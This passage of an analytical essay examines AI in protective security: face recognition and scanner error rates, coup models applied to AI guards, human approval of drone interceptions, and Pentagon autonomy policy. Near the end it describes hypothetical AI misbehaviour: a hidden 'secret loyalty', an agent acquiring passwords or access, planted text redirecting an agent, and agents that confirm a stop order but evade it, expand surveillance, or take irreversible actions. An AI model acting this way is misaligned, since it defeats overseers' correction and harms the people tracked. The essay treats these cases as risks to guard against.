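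Small trials are even harder to interpret. At the Welsh port of Holyhead in November 2025, police scanned about 7,500 faces without an incorrect alert, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. By a standard statistical rule, zero errors in 7,500 trials is consistent with a true error rate as high as one in 2,500, or 20 false alerts in our crowd of 50,000. The 25-officer Sentry pilot may have the same problem.

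Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts involved people from black ethnic backgrounds. BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* reports that the force called the sample very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. That is fair, but such a small sample can't rule out a real difference either. Tom Quinn's *ICO Demands “Urgent Clarity” on Police Facial Recognition Bias* reports a large difference in a test of another British police system, which searches the Police National Database with a still image. Its false positive rate was 5.5% for black subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 0.04% for white subjects. Because that system searches old photographs, its rates don't carry over to live cameras.

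### The White House pilot

The Secret Service's own test, the 2018–19 White House pilot with employee volunteers, left almost no evidence. The system also checked the faces of members of the public, who could not opt out. According to Euronews' *Secret Service tests facial recognition surveillance system outside White House* (2018), the agency wrote that people who objected "may choose to avoid the area".

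Public accounts don't include the system's hit rate or false alert rate, or the agency's reasons for deciding against using it and deleting the data. The software may have performed badly, or the system may have been too expensive or too hard to staff. The decision is therefore weak evidence about Helix, which came years later.

Even good results would not have shown how well the system recognizes people who have made threats. The agency could take clear photographs of its employees, who had no reason to avoid the cameras. But it may have only an old or blurred picture of a man who has written threats, and he may avoid the cameras if he knows about them.

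Still, the agency tested the system before deciding whether to rely on it. It was less careful with outside face recognition services. According to Biometric Update, from 2019 until some time in 2022 it used such services, including Clearview AI, without requiring training in how to choose a suitable photograph or interpret a result. The agency told GAO that it had stopped using them by April 2023.

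### Weapons scanners and video analysis

A weapons scanner detects objects, so it needs no watchlist. In summer 2024, New York police tested scanners from the company Evolv at 20 subway stations for 30 days. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports 118 false positives in 2,749 scans, a rate of 4.29%. The scanners also detected 12 knives, according to ArcaMax, though the police disclosed little about them. If every knife counts as a correct alert, about 9% of the alerts were correct.

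At that rate, a dinner with 2,000 guests would lead to about 86 needless searches. Guards might accept that, because they can check a bag quickly. The trial can't show how many guns the scanners would miss, because nobody knows whether any guns passed through them. The police also didn't disclose how many riders refused a scan. No later New York results seem to be public.

France ran a broader experiment around the 2024 Olympics. A 2023 law let the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes use software to watch video for events such as intrusions, abandoned bags and dense crowds. The software did not identify anyone, and staff checked the alerts. The official evaluation, the Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), includes these figures from RATP during the Olympics:

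| Event | Correct alerts | False alerts | Operationally relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry to a forbidden area | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| Dense crowd | 305 | 41 | 1 |

About three quarters of the alerts were correct, but fewer than 1% were relevant to the security staff. A maintenance worker on the tracks, for example, is in a forbidden area, but nobody needs to intervene. At SNCF, 81 of the 102 abandoned objects that the software correctly flagged during the Games were cleaning equipment. Face recognition has the same weakness, since a system can correctly identify a man on the list who has come only to see the parade.

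Only Cannes tested gun detection. At the film festival, the software raised alarms over outstretched arms and people scratching their noses, and it missed some guns that police officers wore close to their bodies. It did better at the Christmas market, after the city switched to cameras mounted lower and adjusted the settings, and it spotted the weapons of soldiers on patrol. A blunt katana, won at a fairground stall, set off the only gun alert that brought officers to the scene.

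The software at the festival also raised more alarms than staff could handle. They got through 25,639 of the 37,194 alarms, and none of those they handled required an officer on the ground. Nearly a third went unhandled, so staff could easily have missed a real warning.

Missed incidents were harder to count, because someone would have had to watch all the video and compare it with the alerts. The evaluators wanted staff to stage incidents, such as leaving a bag on a platform, to test whether the software detected them. Operators also adjusted some settings to reduce alerts. RATP set the speed threshold for a crowd surge so high that the software reported none during the Olympics, which doesn't show whether it would have detected one.

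Two of the findings apply fairly directly to protective services. Operators calibrated the cameras in good weather before the Games, and heavy rain then degraded detection so much that they temporarily turned some cameras off. A service that visits a new city every week has little time to calibrate them. The software also added little at entrances where police were already stationed, and was more useful near the rowing venue, on a large uninhabited island without permanent patrols. A protective service might therefore gain more from using it on distant roofs and service roads than at the main gate.

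The French Sénat concluded in 2025 that the results were too limited to justify either keeping or dropping the system.

### Why attacks are harder to predict than faces are to match

Predictions of violence are often impossible to verify, unlike face matches, where the man at the gate either is or isn't the man in the photograph. Suppose software flags a man's posts, agents interview him, his brother takes away his rifle, and no attack follows. The warning may have prevented an attack, or the man may never have intended one. Developers still have to label his case before they can train or test the software on it, and either label could be wrong.

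They also have few attacks to learn from, and attackers fit no single profile. The warning signs that agents look for also occur in people who never hurt anyone, and an attacker can keep his plans secret.

Because attacks are rare, software that catches most future attackers can still produce mostly false alerts. Suppose, for illustration, that 10,000 people post threats and ten of them would really attack. Software that flags nine of the ten, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, would produce about 500 false alerts, so fewer than 2% of its alerts would be right. In face recognition, a higher threshold for declaring a match helps because two photographs of one person usually resemble each other more than photographs of strangers do. But a future attacker and someone who is only furious can write the same sentence, and a higher threshold can't separate them.

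Results from the French trial suggest that even simple behaviour is difficult for software to recognise. The fall-detection software struggled to distinguish people who had fallen from people lying down on purpose, and in Cannes it once mistook the pavement for a person. Inferring intention from what someone writes or does is much harder.

### Who pays for the errors

False alerts mostly harm members of the public. In London the harm has usually been small. According to the Thames Gazette's *Live Facial Recognition Use to be expanded in London*, live facial recognition wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, and police spoke briefly to six of them and did not stop the other four. But in 2024 police detained Shaun Thompson, a community worker, after a false match. He and Big Brother Watch challenged the technology in the High Court and lost in April 2026.

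The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States by March 2026. Police held one of those arrested, Porcha Woodruff, for 11 hours over a carjacking when she was eight months pregnant, although video showed that the suspect was not pregnant. Officers at a checkpoint carry guns and have far less time to notice such a mismatch, and people tend to accept a machine's advice. A false alert that a guest is a known threat could get an innocent person hurt.

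A miss can cost the life of the protectee, an agent or, as at Butler, a bystander.

The service chooses the threshold, and misses can hurt it more than false alerts do. A miss that ends in an attack brings inquiries and resignations, while most people who answer a few questions at a gate never complain. That gives a service a reason to prefer a loose setting, but only up to a point, because every false alert also takes up a guard's attention. In the worked example, the stricter threshold removes more than 49 false alerts per event but lets one more listed person in ten walk past. A protectee may think the stricter threshold isn't worth the added risk, while the people it would spare from questioning might well disagree.

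## Why a capable guard is hard to control

A more accurate system spares more people from needless questioning, but it is also more useful to anyone who wants to use it for other purposes. Political scientists call the human version of this problem the guardianship dilemma, in which a guard strong enough to protect a ruler or a state may also be strong enough to threaten it. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) begins with Machiavelli's warning that a prince can't trust an able mercenary captain, who will seek his own greatness, while a bad captain will lose the prince's wars.

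Rulers have good reason to fear their armies. McMahon and Slantchev cite a count in which coups made up more than two-thirds of unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. A protective service is much smaller than an army, but its members stand closer to the ruler.

Three formal models of what a ruler can do about the dilemma have conflicting implications for whether to hire an able guard. They mostly concern armies and autocracies, where one person picks the commander and a coup is a real possibility. How far they apply to a protective service and its software depends on which of their assumptions hold there.

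### Choosing a duller agent

In *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011), the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin consider a ruler, his chief agent and an outside enemy who may be weak or strong. The ruler chooses how competent an agent to hire and what to pay him. The agent then either defends the ruler or betrays him by doing nothing. As McMahon and Slantchev summarise the model, the agent knows more about the enemy than the ruler does, and his competence is how well he can tell whether the enemy is weak.

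A perceptive security chief is dangerous because, when he learns of a plot, he can work out whether it has a real chance and whether he would gain by letting it succeed. A dull one can't judge the odds, so he has less reason to gamble on betrayal. He is more loyal on average, and the ruler can pay him less. The ruler still won't hire a complete fool, because a chief who can't recognise a weak enemy wastes resources fighting it.

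A weak ruler has the strongest reason to accept this bargain. His enemies are more likely to win, which makes betrayal more tempting to an agent who can judge the odds. His threats are also less of a deterrent, since he can punish a traitor only if he survives the treason.

One of the two economists called this a "toy model" in a Moscow Times column, *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013). He compared it to the simple picture of the atom taught in school, which gives a rough idea of how things work but is often no use for precise estimates. McMahon and Slantchev object more specifically that competence in this model has nothing to do with the ability to defeat the enemy. If a dull agent also makes defeat more likely, a ruler who hires him to save on pay may lose far more than he saves.

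Egorov and Sonin later built a model that runs over time, in which repression reduces the threat to a ruler but raises the stakes for him, so he puts more weight on loyalty than on competence. They wanted to explain disasters such as Mao's Great Leap Forward, where better-informed subordinates had no chance to stop the decision.

In both models the danger starts outside the palace. Gehlbach's *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present* previews a newer model, written with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja, in which the agent may seize power for himself. The ruler can also choose to have no agent, as Idi Amin did in Uganda. Rulers who recruit one generally avoid people who are too incompetent or too competent. The three scholars call this the Molotov Principle, after Stalin's deputy, who was competent but less so than Trotsky. More competent rulers accept more competent agents, as Atatürk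 did with İsmet İnönü, but Gehlbach regards such partnerships as exceptions.

### When an outside threat keeps a guard loyal

McMahon and Slantchev give the opposite advice about competence. In their model, a ruler first chooses a general's competence, military resources and social group. A general whose group lives better than others under the existing regime has less to gain by overthrowing it. The general then decides whether to attempt a coup. Afterwards, whoever is in charge must face an outside threat, such as a foreign army or a rebellion.

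A general's strength, *s*, is his competence multiplied by his resources. If the ruler's own defences have a strength of 1, a coup by the general succeeds with probability *s*/(*s* + 1). He defeats an outside threat of size *T* with probability *s*/(*s* + *T*). So a general with a strength of 4 would succeed in four coups out of five and beat a threat of size 4 half the time.

Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, and death or prison is worth 0. Loyal service is worth *b*, which lies somewhere in between. A coup costs him *c* whether or not it succeeds. McMahon and Slantchev assume that *b* + *c* is less than 1, which means that any general would seize power if success were certain and there were no outside threat. He compares two amounts:

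- Loyalty is worth *b* × *s*/(*s* + *T*).
- A coup is worth *s*/(*s* + 1) × *s*/(*s* + *T*) − *c*.

The chance of beating the threat affects the value of both ruling and loyal service, because a general who seizes power inherits the old ruler's enemies. A larger threat lowers both values, but the losses from staging a coup stay the same. Once the threat is large enough, the extra gain from ruling is smaller than those losses, and the general stays loyal.

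If the ruler knows how large the threat is, and it is not negligible, she always hires the most competent general she can find. She can offset his talent by giving him fewer troops, because only the product of the two matters. Talent costs her nothing in the model while troops cost money, so a brilliant general with a small army is cheaper than a mediocre one with a large army of the same strength. She also prefers generals from the most favoured groups. If even they would rebel when given the resources the threat requires, she cuts those resources until they wouldn't, which prevents coups but may leave the army too weak for its job.

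All this holds only if the ruler can adjust the general's resources as finely as she likes. But a right-hand man's power often comes from his contacts and his knowledge of the regime, which a ruler can't ration like ammunition. That may be one reason rulers avoid the most talented agents in the model Gehlbach describes.

### A worked example

An outside threat can change a guard's choice between loyalty and a coup. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ruling is worth 100 to him and loyal service 30, and that a coup succeeds half the time. With no outside threat, a coup is worth 50 on average, so he rebels. Now suppose there is a threat that he beats with probability 0.6 if he has stayed loyal but only 0.3 after a coup, because the fighting has weakened his force. A coup is now worth 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 and loyalty 0.6 × 30 = 18, so he stays loyal.

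McMahon and Slantchev's 2015 model differs slightly because it gives the guard the same chance of beating the threat whether or not he has rebelled. If that chance is 0.6, a coup is worth 30 to him and loyalty 18. If a coup had no cost, he would rebel however large the threat, because a larger threat would reduce both amounts in the same proportion. In their model, the fixed cost of a coup produces loyalty. If that cost is 10, the guard becomes loyal once his chance of beating the threat is 0.5 or less.

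| Guard's chance against the threat | Cost of a coup | Value of a coup | Value of loyalty | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 50 | 30 | Coup |
| 0.6 if loyal, 0.3 after a coup | 0 | 15 | 18 | Loyalty |
| 0.6 either way | 0 | 30 | 18 | Coup |
| 0.6 either way | 10 | 20 | 18 | Coup |
| 0.4 either way | 10 | 10 | 12 | Loyalty |

The version in the second row applies only if the coup is very destructive. By the 2015 formula, a guard whose chance falls from 0.6 to 0.3 has lost about 70% of his strength. A battle between army units might do that much damage, but an hour-long palace coup probably wouldn't. For a small, quick coup, the version with a fixed cost is more believable, though it requires a source for that cost, such as the risk of prison or the difficulty of recruiting accomplices.

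### When the ruler misjudges the threat

McMahon and Slantchev argue that rulers fail to prevent coups because armies often know more than rulers do about the dangers a country faces. Suppose the threat is either small or large, and only the general knows which. A ruler who is fairly sure it is small equips the general just well enough to meet a small threat, and he stays loyal whether the threat is small or large. A ruler who thinks it is probably large equips him better, and he rebels if it turns out to be small.

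The values that the two political scientists use for their graphs give an idea of the stakes. The large threat there is four times the size of the small one. Their formulas then give these chances that the ruler survives both the general and the threat:

| | Threat is small | Threat is large |
|---|---|---|
| Ruler equips the general for a small threat | 69% (loyal) | 35% (loyal) |
| Ruler equips the general for a large threat | 4% (coup) | 50% (loyal) |

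Fear of a coup lowers even the 69% chance of survival. If the general's loyalty were certain, the ruler would give him over a third more resources against the small threat and survive 75% of the time. Her chance of survival falls to 4% in the other case because the coup succeeds four times in five, and if it fails she has to meet the threat without her general. An uncertain ruler would make the larger allocation slightly smaller, which would change the bottom row somewhat, but overestimating the threat would still be far more dangerous for her than underestimating it.

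### Letting the ruler fall

A guard can also betray a ruler without wanting to replace him. *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* (Paine, 2022) models a dictator, an army and a mass movement from outside the regime. The dictator chooses between prioritizing the army's competence and taking measures against coups. The army can defend him, overthrow him, or decline to fight the movement and let him fall.

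Paine argues that competent armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have little reason to risk their lives for the old ruler. Even an army that would never attempt a coup may then be useless to him in an uprising. Dictators give priority to competence only when they face a radical movement that threatens the existence of everyone in the regime's elite, because a competent army stays loyal only against such a movement.

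The worked example can illustrate this, though the added numbers are not Paine's. In its last row, the guard stayed loyal because loyalty was worth 12 to him and his alternative was worth 10. If the rebels would keep employing him on terms worth 20 to him, he does best to stand aside. A stronger rebellion makes this worse for the ruler because it lowers the value of loyalty without changing the 20. If the rebels would shoot him instead, standing aside is worth nothing, so he fights.

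A grave threat does not guarantee a guard's loyalty, because he also cares about what the attackers would do to him. Even without an army, a bodyguard can betray an official by arriving late or deliberately ignoring an attack, and investigators may never be able to distinguish this from incompetence.

### What the record of coups shows

McMahon and Slantchev discuss two statistical studies that found that coups are less likely when a country is at war or in an international crisis. This fits their model, but each study has its own explanation. One suggests that an army at war has fewer chances to plot and is less sure who would join a coup. The other, by Cemal Eren Arbatli and Ekim Arbatli, suggests that a crisis rallies the public behind the ruler and lets him make believable promises to the army. The correlation alone can't show which explanation is right.

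Two of the paper's own cases fit its argument poorly. In Mali, soldiers overthrew the president in March 2012, during a Tuareg rebellion. Syria had at least eight successful coups between 1950 and 1970, a period of constant tension with Israel. McMahon and Slantchev use both cases to show that a new ruler inherits the old one's enemies. But in both, officers rebelled while an obvious enemy was nearby. Perhaps those officers thought the enemy weaker than their presidents did. However, McMahon and Slantchev admit that disagreement about a threat is difficult to measure directly, and without a measure, a defender of the model could explain away almost any coup.

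Coup-proofing means weakening or dividing armed forces so that they can't seize power. A ruler might set up a rival paramilitary force, scatter army units, or make commanders communicate only through a central office. According to McMahon and Slantchev, Jonathan Powell's 2012 study found that measures such as parallel forces and a large security and surveillance apparatus reduce both the risk of a coup and its chance of success.

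Powell also found that larger military budgets do not make coups more likely to succeed. But these budgets include salaries and pensions, which give officers a reason to be content, as well as weapons and training, which help them fight. So although the finding seems to count against a model in which a better-equipped general is more dangerous, it can't settle whether weapons alone raise the danger.

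Coup-proofing that keeps commanders from coordinating a coup may also keep them from coordinating a defence. Philip Roessler, who studied sub-Saharan Africa, wrote that a ruler who drives a rival ethnic group out of the army reduces the risk of a coup but may face a civil war instead.

The evidence on whether rulers deliberately choose incompetent commanders is thinner. McMahon and Slantchev argue that Saddam Hussein, who seems an obvious example, wanted competent commanders all along. Many of the loyalists who led Iraq's invasion of Iran in 1980 proved incompetent, they argue, because he had mistaken party membership for a sign of competence. They followed 27 members of his high command from 1987–88 into the first years after the war. If he had feared able generals, we would expect him to have removed them once the danger had passed, but 19 of them kept their posts or won promotion. Two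 retired, two died, and McMahon and Slantchev found no information on the other four.

The two political scientists call this evidence only suggestive, and it may be weaker than that. It covers one ruler, and the generals he kept may have been the ones he trusted most. Iraq also invaded Kuwait in August 1990, so he soon had a new reason to want good commanders.

### From soldiers to software

These models describe people, and applying them to AI is an argument by analogy that still lacks direct evidence. A human guard's loyalty depends on his pay, fears and beliefs, while an AI system's behaviour depends on its training, its instructions, the data and equipment it can access, and who can change any of these.

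Wages and punishment therefore do not carry over directly. In the 2015 model, loyalty depends mainly on what guards gain by serving and what they risk by staging a coup, but a camera system has no salary or life to lose. It also has no reason to become more loyal as an attack approaches, because the attack can't kill it. A developer could perhaps train an AI system to avoid being shut down and then use shutdown as a threat, but this would make the system harder to control, which is a worse problem than the one it was meant to solve.

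Wages and punishment still work on the people around the system. An administrator who can change the watch list, the match threshold and the list of people who receive alerts holds much of the power that the general has in the models, although nobody thinks of him as a guard. He may also need fewer accomplices than a general, who has to recruit others in secret and win over or neutralise the units outside the plot. The vendor's staff may have similar power if they can send updates.

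Applied to AI, the advice to hire the ablest general and limit his resources means buying the most accurate system and limiting its access. This may work even better for software, because an agency can withdraw a permission in seconds, whereas a ruler who tries to take tanks away from a general may provoke the coup she fears. The advice applies less well to an AI agent that can find passwords or persuade people to grant it access. Such an agent can use its skill to gain more access, so the agency no longer controls skill and access separately.

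Choosing a less capable system does little to make it more loyal. In the 2011 model, the less capable agent is safer because he can't tell when betrayal would benefit him. Ordinary face recognition software doesn't look for chances to betray anyone, so a less capable version only makes more errors. But if someone had given an AI system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve someone other than its declared authority, greater capability would make it better at choosing when to act on that loyalty.

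In their 2015 model, McMahon and Slantchev treat military resources as equally useful against an outside enemy and against the ruler, but they concede that submarines and fighter jets may be of little use in a coup. Protective tools also differ in how easily they can be misused. X-ray screening software would hardly help anyone seize power or harass an opponent, while the Helix camera system can track an opponent as easily as an attacker. A service that needs more capability can look first for tools like X-ray screening, although they won't meet every threat.

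Matching power to the threat also works when the guard is software, because it limits what the guard can do whatever its motives are. McMahon and Slantchev point out that their game ends once the ruler or general has faced the threat, while in practice a ruler may then be left with a strong army and no enemy to keep it loyal. Unlike an army, a software permission can be set to expire. For instance, a protective service could permit a wide camera search for the two days of a summit and have the permission lapse on the third.

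Someone still has to judge how large the threat is. In the 2015 model, the problem comes from the general's private knowledge. A protective service has the same advantage over the legislators who fund it, because it counts the threats itself. If software sorts the threats, its settings help determine how many look serious, and so how much more software the agency seems to need. This can happen without anyone intending it. A second estimate from a body that neither runs the system nor gains from its budget would reduce the service's advantage.

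Dividing power among several guards still works in part when the guards are AI systems. One office might decide who goes on a watch list while another runs the cameras and a third controls the equipment that brings down drones. Someone who took control of one office would still lack the other two. But this check can be weaker than the one between rival regiments, which have different commanders, because separate AI systems may share a model, a vendor or an administrator. Two copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes, and one malicious update could corrupt both.

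Division can also reduce capability, as coup-proofing does. The separate radios at Butler had a similar effect, though nobody had separated them to prevent a coup. A service that splits its systems for safety has to make sure the systems can still pass warnings to each other, even if they can't control each other's equipment.

Anyone who can stop a protective system can also leave the protectee exposed at a moment of their choosing, as a human guard can by standing aside. At Butler, a saboteur with pliers could have done as much harm as the broken cable did. A service could require two people to agree before anyone switches off a defence during an event. That would make sabotage harder, but it would also delay an officer who needs to stop a malfunctioning interceptor.

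In all three models, a guard is loyal if he keeps the ruler in power. This definition fits a democracy badly because it counts a guard as loyal even when he helps a defeated president stay in office. To cover this case, a model would need at least one more player, such as a court or a legislature, that wants the president safe from assassins but also wants protection against the president.

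## Human approval, response time and limits on autonomy

Limits on what a system can reach leave open whether it must wait for a person's approval before it acts. Waiting gives someone a chance to catch a mistake, but an attack may be over before that person decides. The problem is clearest with drones, because a drone's distance and speed determine how many seconds are available.

### Approval, veto and permission in advance

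A system under human approval cannot act until a person agrees, while a system under human veto acts unless a person stops it in time. Military writers describe the person as "in the loop" when approving and "on the loop" when holding a veto. The difference matters most when the person doesn't respond. If an officer's radio fails during a drone attack, an interceptor that needs approval does not launch and the drone gets through, while an interceptor under a veto launches. Approval therefore suits situations where a wrong action would be worse than a missed threat, and a veto suits situations where a missed threat would be worse.

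People can also authorise action in advance within a fixed zone. A commander might decide at noon that, between seven and ten that evening, the interceptor may net any drone that crosses a line over an empty car park. A person still makes the decision, but hours before anyone knows which drone it will apply to. This works only if everything that enters the zone is a proper target, because the interceptor would also net a friendly camera drone that drifted over the line.

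Many machines can run under more than one of these arrangements. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius, an attack drone made by Anduril. It can carry out a whole mission by itself, and Anduril has marketed it with an operator on the loop, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must approve each strike.

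If human approval depends only on a setting, someone can change it. When a protective service buys an interceptor with an automatic mode and promises never to use that mode, the promise limits the service's conduct but leaves the capability in place. To check the promise, outsiders would need to know who can switch modes and whether switching leaves a record.

### A worked drone case

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a radar detects a drone 1,500 m from a protectee and the guards have to stop it before it gets closer than 300 m. Software takes 5 seconds to classify the drone as a threat, an officer takes 15 seconds to approve an interception, and the interceptor takes 15 seconds to reach the drone, for a total of 35 seconds.

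The drone has 1,200 m to cover. At 25 m/s that takes 48 seconds, which leaves enough time for human approval, with 13 seconds to spare. At 40 m/s it takes 30 seconds, and the interceptor arrives five seconds late.

Dropping the approval would shorten the sequence to 20 seconds, but better sensors can sometimes make it possible to keep human control. A radar that detects the drone at 1,700 m would allow enough time for the approval, because the drone would then need 35 seconds to reach the 300 m line. At this speed, each second of approval time requires 40 m of detection range, so the full 15 seconds require 600 m.

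| Detection range | Drone speed | Time available | With approval (35 s) | Without approval (20 s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 m | 25 m/s | 48 s | 13 s to spare | 28 s to spare |
| 1,500 m | 40 m/s | 30 s | 5 s late | 10 s to spare |
| 1,700 m | 40 m/s | 35 s | Just in time | 15 s to spare |
| 800 m | 40 m/s | 12.5 s | 22.5 s late | 7.5 s late |

The better radar has to both detect and classify the drone at the longer range. If it needs another five seconds to distinguish a distant drone from a bird, the advantage disappears. A response that is only "just in time" also leaves no extra time for an officer who is slow to approve it. To allow for approvals that take 25 seconds, a service would need to detect the drone at 2,100 m.

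The last row describes a drone that takes off from a roof 800 m away. Radar can't detect it before takeoff, and removing the officer from the decision doesn't help either. The guards would have to secure the roof beforehand or find a faster way to stop the drone.

Changing the order of the steps can also save time. The interceptor could launch as soon as the software classifies the drone, with approval required only before it fires its net. The officer would decide while the interceptor is in flight, and the whole sequence, including approval, would take 20 seconds. This works because an interceptor can turn back after launch. The drawback is more flights over people's heads, including some launched because the software mistook a bird for a drone.

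Approval is much harder when several drones approach at once. If two drones approach together at 25 m/s and one officer approves the interceptions one at a time, the second interceptor arrives after 50 seconds, two seconds too late. The officer could approve both with one decision, but then one mistake would affect both interceptions. Quinn told CBS News that the Secret Service is building its drone programme on lessons from the war in Ukraine, so the agency is probably planning for more than a single hobby drone.

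### When the officer just agrees

Those 15 seconds of delay are justified only if the officer sometimes refuses. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice too readily, can turn approval into a formality.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges during a simulated flight. Some had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses, and the others had only the gauges. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid made a wrong recommendation, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though reliable gauges contradicted it. The participants were students doing an unfamiliar task, so the percentages may not hold for trained officers.

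Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice that they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, people with a little knowledge trusted it too much, and the excess trust levelled off among those who knew the most. If officers behave the same way, a short training course could make them more likely to trust AI too much.

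In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot air defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both people aboard. The system had classified the plane as a missile aimed at radars. A British board of inquiry found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and that the army trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The crew had four times as long as the officer in the drone example, but still shot down a friendly plane. Less than two weeks later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

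To check whether its own officers do better, a protective service can mix staged false alarms into their training and count how many they reject. If an officer approves every interception, including those of birds in the staged alarms, the approval step adds 15 seconds and prevents no mistaken interceptions.

### The Pentagon's human-judgment rule

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09, is the US Defense Department's (now the Department of War's) formal policy on how much its weapons may do alone. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't bind the Secret Service, which belongs to another department, but it is a detailed public model for a similar problem.

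The rule does not require a person to approve every shot. As Just Security explains, "appropriate" has no agreed definition, and the United States told the United Nations in 2016 that it had deliberately left the term vague because the right level of judgment depends on the setting. A commander might meet the standard by approving each target or by authorising action in advance after studying the zone and the weapon.

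Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. A large enough change to a weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings requires a new review. That requirement is especially important for software, because a maker can update it without visibly changing the weapon.

The directive exempts some defensive systems from this senior review. One exemption covers weapons that defend an occupied installation against sudden or massed attacks, if they select only objects as targets and an operator supervises them. Another covers systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, even without supervision. So a jammer on a military base could probably select and disable drones by itself without the senior review, while a net interceptor would need a supervising operator to qualify for an exemption.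 Both would still be subject to the ordinary reviews and the general rule on human judgment.

The exemptions fit the drone example quite well, because time is short and the only loss from a mistaken interception is usually a drone. They fit less well over a crowd, where the intercepted drone could fall on people.

The directive also requires a weapon to finish its task within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise to stop or ask the operator. An interceptor with permission to act over the car park would therefore have to break off or ask before following a target towards the spectators. Just Security describes a harder case, in which a brigade approves a drone attack on a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. The directive does not make clear whether the approval still covers each tank separately. An officer who approves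 action against a group of drones could face the same problem if the group splits up.

The directive does not cover unarmed platforms, cyber capabilities or systems that are not weapons. It would therefore not cover the Helix cameras or an AI agent that reads threats, even if the military ran them.

A written policy also doesn't guarantee that projects will follow it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects. Four said that their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI principles, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Nobody can veto a system's actions if nobody is monitoring it. However, some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten out of more than 300 is a small sample.

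### Pressure to wait less

The directive's wording may change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, covers a separate document, the military's targeting doctrine, which was revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes an expected shift from current practice, in which people initiate actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which in the terms used here is a move from approval to veto. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

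Defence secretary Pete Hegseth has also tried to speed up the use of counter-drone equipment. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that his memorandum of September 28 tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Anyone who rejects a request has to sign an explanation, and lawyers should finish reviewing a counter-drone weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he issued a corrected version in November.

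The memorandum covers buying and fielding equipment and does not change the rules for using it in operations. A government can cut the months of paperwork before a radar arrives and still keep the 15 seconds of thought before an interception. In the worked example, faster delivery of a longer-range radar would make human approval possible.

Conflict may still push states to give up control over AI. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) argue that smaller wars could favour AI systems that are harder to control, if safety measures reduce capability, autonomy or speed of deployment. They call this the most speculative part of their paper, and note that armed forces also want predictable weapons. A protective service that has just survived an attack may feel a similar pressure. The strength of that pressure will depend partly on whether anyone has worked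 out how much human approval slows the service's response.

### Who may bring down a drone

The Secret Service's power to stop drones comes from a 2018 law, now section 124n of Title 6 of the U.S. Code. It lets the secretary of homeland security authorise security staff to act against a drone that poses a credible threat to certain protected facilities and operations, including Secret Service protection. Staff may track the drone, intercept its control signals, warn its pilot, take control of it or seize it. They may also use reasonable force to disable, damage or destroy it. Without such a law, officers who did these things could be breaking federal laws against destroying aircraft and intercepting communications.

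The law does not set a level of human control over the equipment. It authorises "personnel" to act, and an officer who switches on an automatic interceptor arguably acts, so the word may not require a person to make each decision. The credible-threat requirement is a bigger obstacle to approving interceptions in advance. A rule that the interceptor may take any drone in the zone treats every drone there as a credible threat, and the hundreds of drones that officers seized around World Cup matches suggest that not all of them are. Such a rule is more reasonable over a fenced car park than over a public street.

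### How control over an AI agent can fail

An interceptor has one narrow task. An AI agent may get an instruction in ordinary language and choose its own steps over several hours, so a single moment of approval covers much less of what it does. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, lists six ways in which people can lose control of military agents. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiment. Its categories carry over to protective work, as these invented cases show:

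- Interpretive divergence: An officer tells the agent to "keep an eye on" a man who wrote an angry letter, and the agent starts tracking his family as well. An attacker could also cause this by planting misleading text where the agent will read it.
- Correction absorption: The officer orders the agent to stop following a journalist. It confirms the order, then follows the colleague who drives her to work.
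- Belief resistance: An investigator interviews a suspect and finds him harmless, but the agent keeps him at the top of its list because its own evidence points the other way.
- Commitment irreversibility: The agent emails the man's employer, then his landlord, then the local police. It had permission for each message, but together they cost him his job, and nobody can take them back.
- State divergence: The officer thinks the agent is watching three people when the list has grown to forty. Her order to "drop the last one" removes the wrong person.
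- Cascade severance: A hacker takes over one agent in a group. The others treat its odd behaviour as an attack and become harder to correct, which makes them look suspicious to each other in turn.
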